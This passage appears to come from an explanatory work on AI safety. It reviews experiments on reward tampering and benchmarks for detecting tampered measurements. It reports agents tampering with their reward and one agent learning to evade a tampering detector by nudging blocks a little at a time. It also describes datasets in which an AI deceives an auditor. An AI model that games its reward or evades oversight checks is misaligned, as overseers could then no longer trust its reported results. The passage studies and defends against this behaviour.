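| Ordinary reward, penalty for detected tampering | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval, policy gradients | 18% | 13.4 |
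| Decoupled approval, policy gradients | 6% | 13.7 |
| Reward that the agent can't reach | 6% | 14.8 |

Q-learning estimates the value of each action, while policy gradients adjust the policy directly. The agent in the last row had nothing to gain from the blocks, so its 6% probably comes from accidental contact.

Approval accounts for most of the improvement. An agent that considers only its next score won't cross the room to reach the blocks, and the ordinary approval agents tampered only when their route to the apples took them past the blocks. Decoupling removed much of the remaining tampering.

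The approval in these experiments came from a network that had learned the task with secure rewards. A human supervisor would have to judge actions that the agent never carries out, which is harder than judging visible results.

### Detecting tampered measurements

The row with the penalty shows what can go wrong when a designer trains an agent against a detector. Uesato and colleagues trained a network to detect tampering from labelled examples, and it missed no episodes when tested on a new agent that tampered in the usual way. But an agent trained with the penalty learned to alternate between the blocks, moving each a little at a time, and tampered undetected in 46% of episodes.

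That detector at least had labelled examples. In *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*, Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues (2023) consider a designer who can't tell which cases involve tampering. They assume the designer has a trusted dataset of simple cases, where the measurements are known to be right, and an untrusted dataset, where some measurements may be fake.

One of their four datasets consists of short Python programs in which a robber and a protector act on a vault that contains a diamond. Three measurements check the greatest shine in the vault, the greatest hardness, and whether the vault's printed description includes the word "Diamond". In one fake case, the robber takes the diamond, but a rock of equal hardness stays behind and other code has rigged the remaining two measurements. Roger and colleagues wrote the tampering into the data themselves and didn't train an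 AI system to do it.

In the untrusted training data, all three measurements are positive in half the programs, but the diamond is gone in a fifth of those. Rewarding three positive measurements would therefore mean rewarding faked ones one time in five.

A language model first learns to predict the measurements, including the fake ones. To predict that a rigged vault will look full, it may have to represent internally that the diamond is missing. The detection methods try to extract that information, which is the same problem as interpreting a belief state.

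One method uses cases where the measurements contradict each other, which suggests a partly successful attempt at tampering. A simple classifier learns to separate these cases from trusted ones, using the language model's internal activity. Roger and colleagues then test whether it also picks out cases where every measurement is fake. The score is the probability that it ranks a random real success above a random fake one, so guessing gives 0.5.

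The results varied by dataset:

- With the diamonds, four methods beat the simple baselines. Roger and colleagues are inconsistent about how close these came to a classifier trained on the true answers, describing them as close in one place and not close in another.
- In stories about an AI system that has to reach a profit target and may deceive its auditor, the contradiction method did best. It remained far behind a classifier trained on the true answers, which was nearly perfect. Some methods that relied on the trusted stories did worse than guessing.
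- In an artificial text-editing task, the contradiction method again beat the baselines but fell well short of the classifier trained on true answers.
- When the task was to recognise wrong programs that passed all their tests, no method improved much on the baselines. The language model was also poor at predicting the test results in the first place.

The last two datasets contain no failed tampering attempts that leave strong evidence behind. Roger and colleagues consider this unrealistic, but the same pattern could arise with a very capable agent, whose attempts rarely fail.

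Later work on the related problem of detecting anomalous behaviour from a language model's internal activity had equally uneven results. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (2025), the average detector scored between 0.86 and 0.93 on simple arithmetic, on the same scale where guessing gives 0.5. On a dataset about populations, it scored 0.91 for a Mistral model and 0.49 for a Meta model.

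A designer can also keep the detector out of the reward and use it only to decide whether to deploy the finished system. The agent then gets no reward for evading it. Uesato and colleagues recommend this where possible, and their detector would have worked as such a check on the agents trained with ordinary reward. The check is less reliable if the designer keeps retraining until a system passes, because that selects for tampering that the detector misses.
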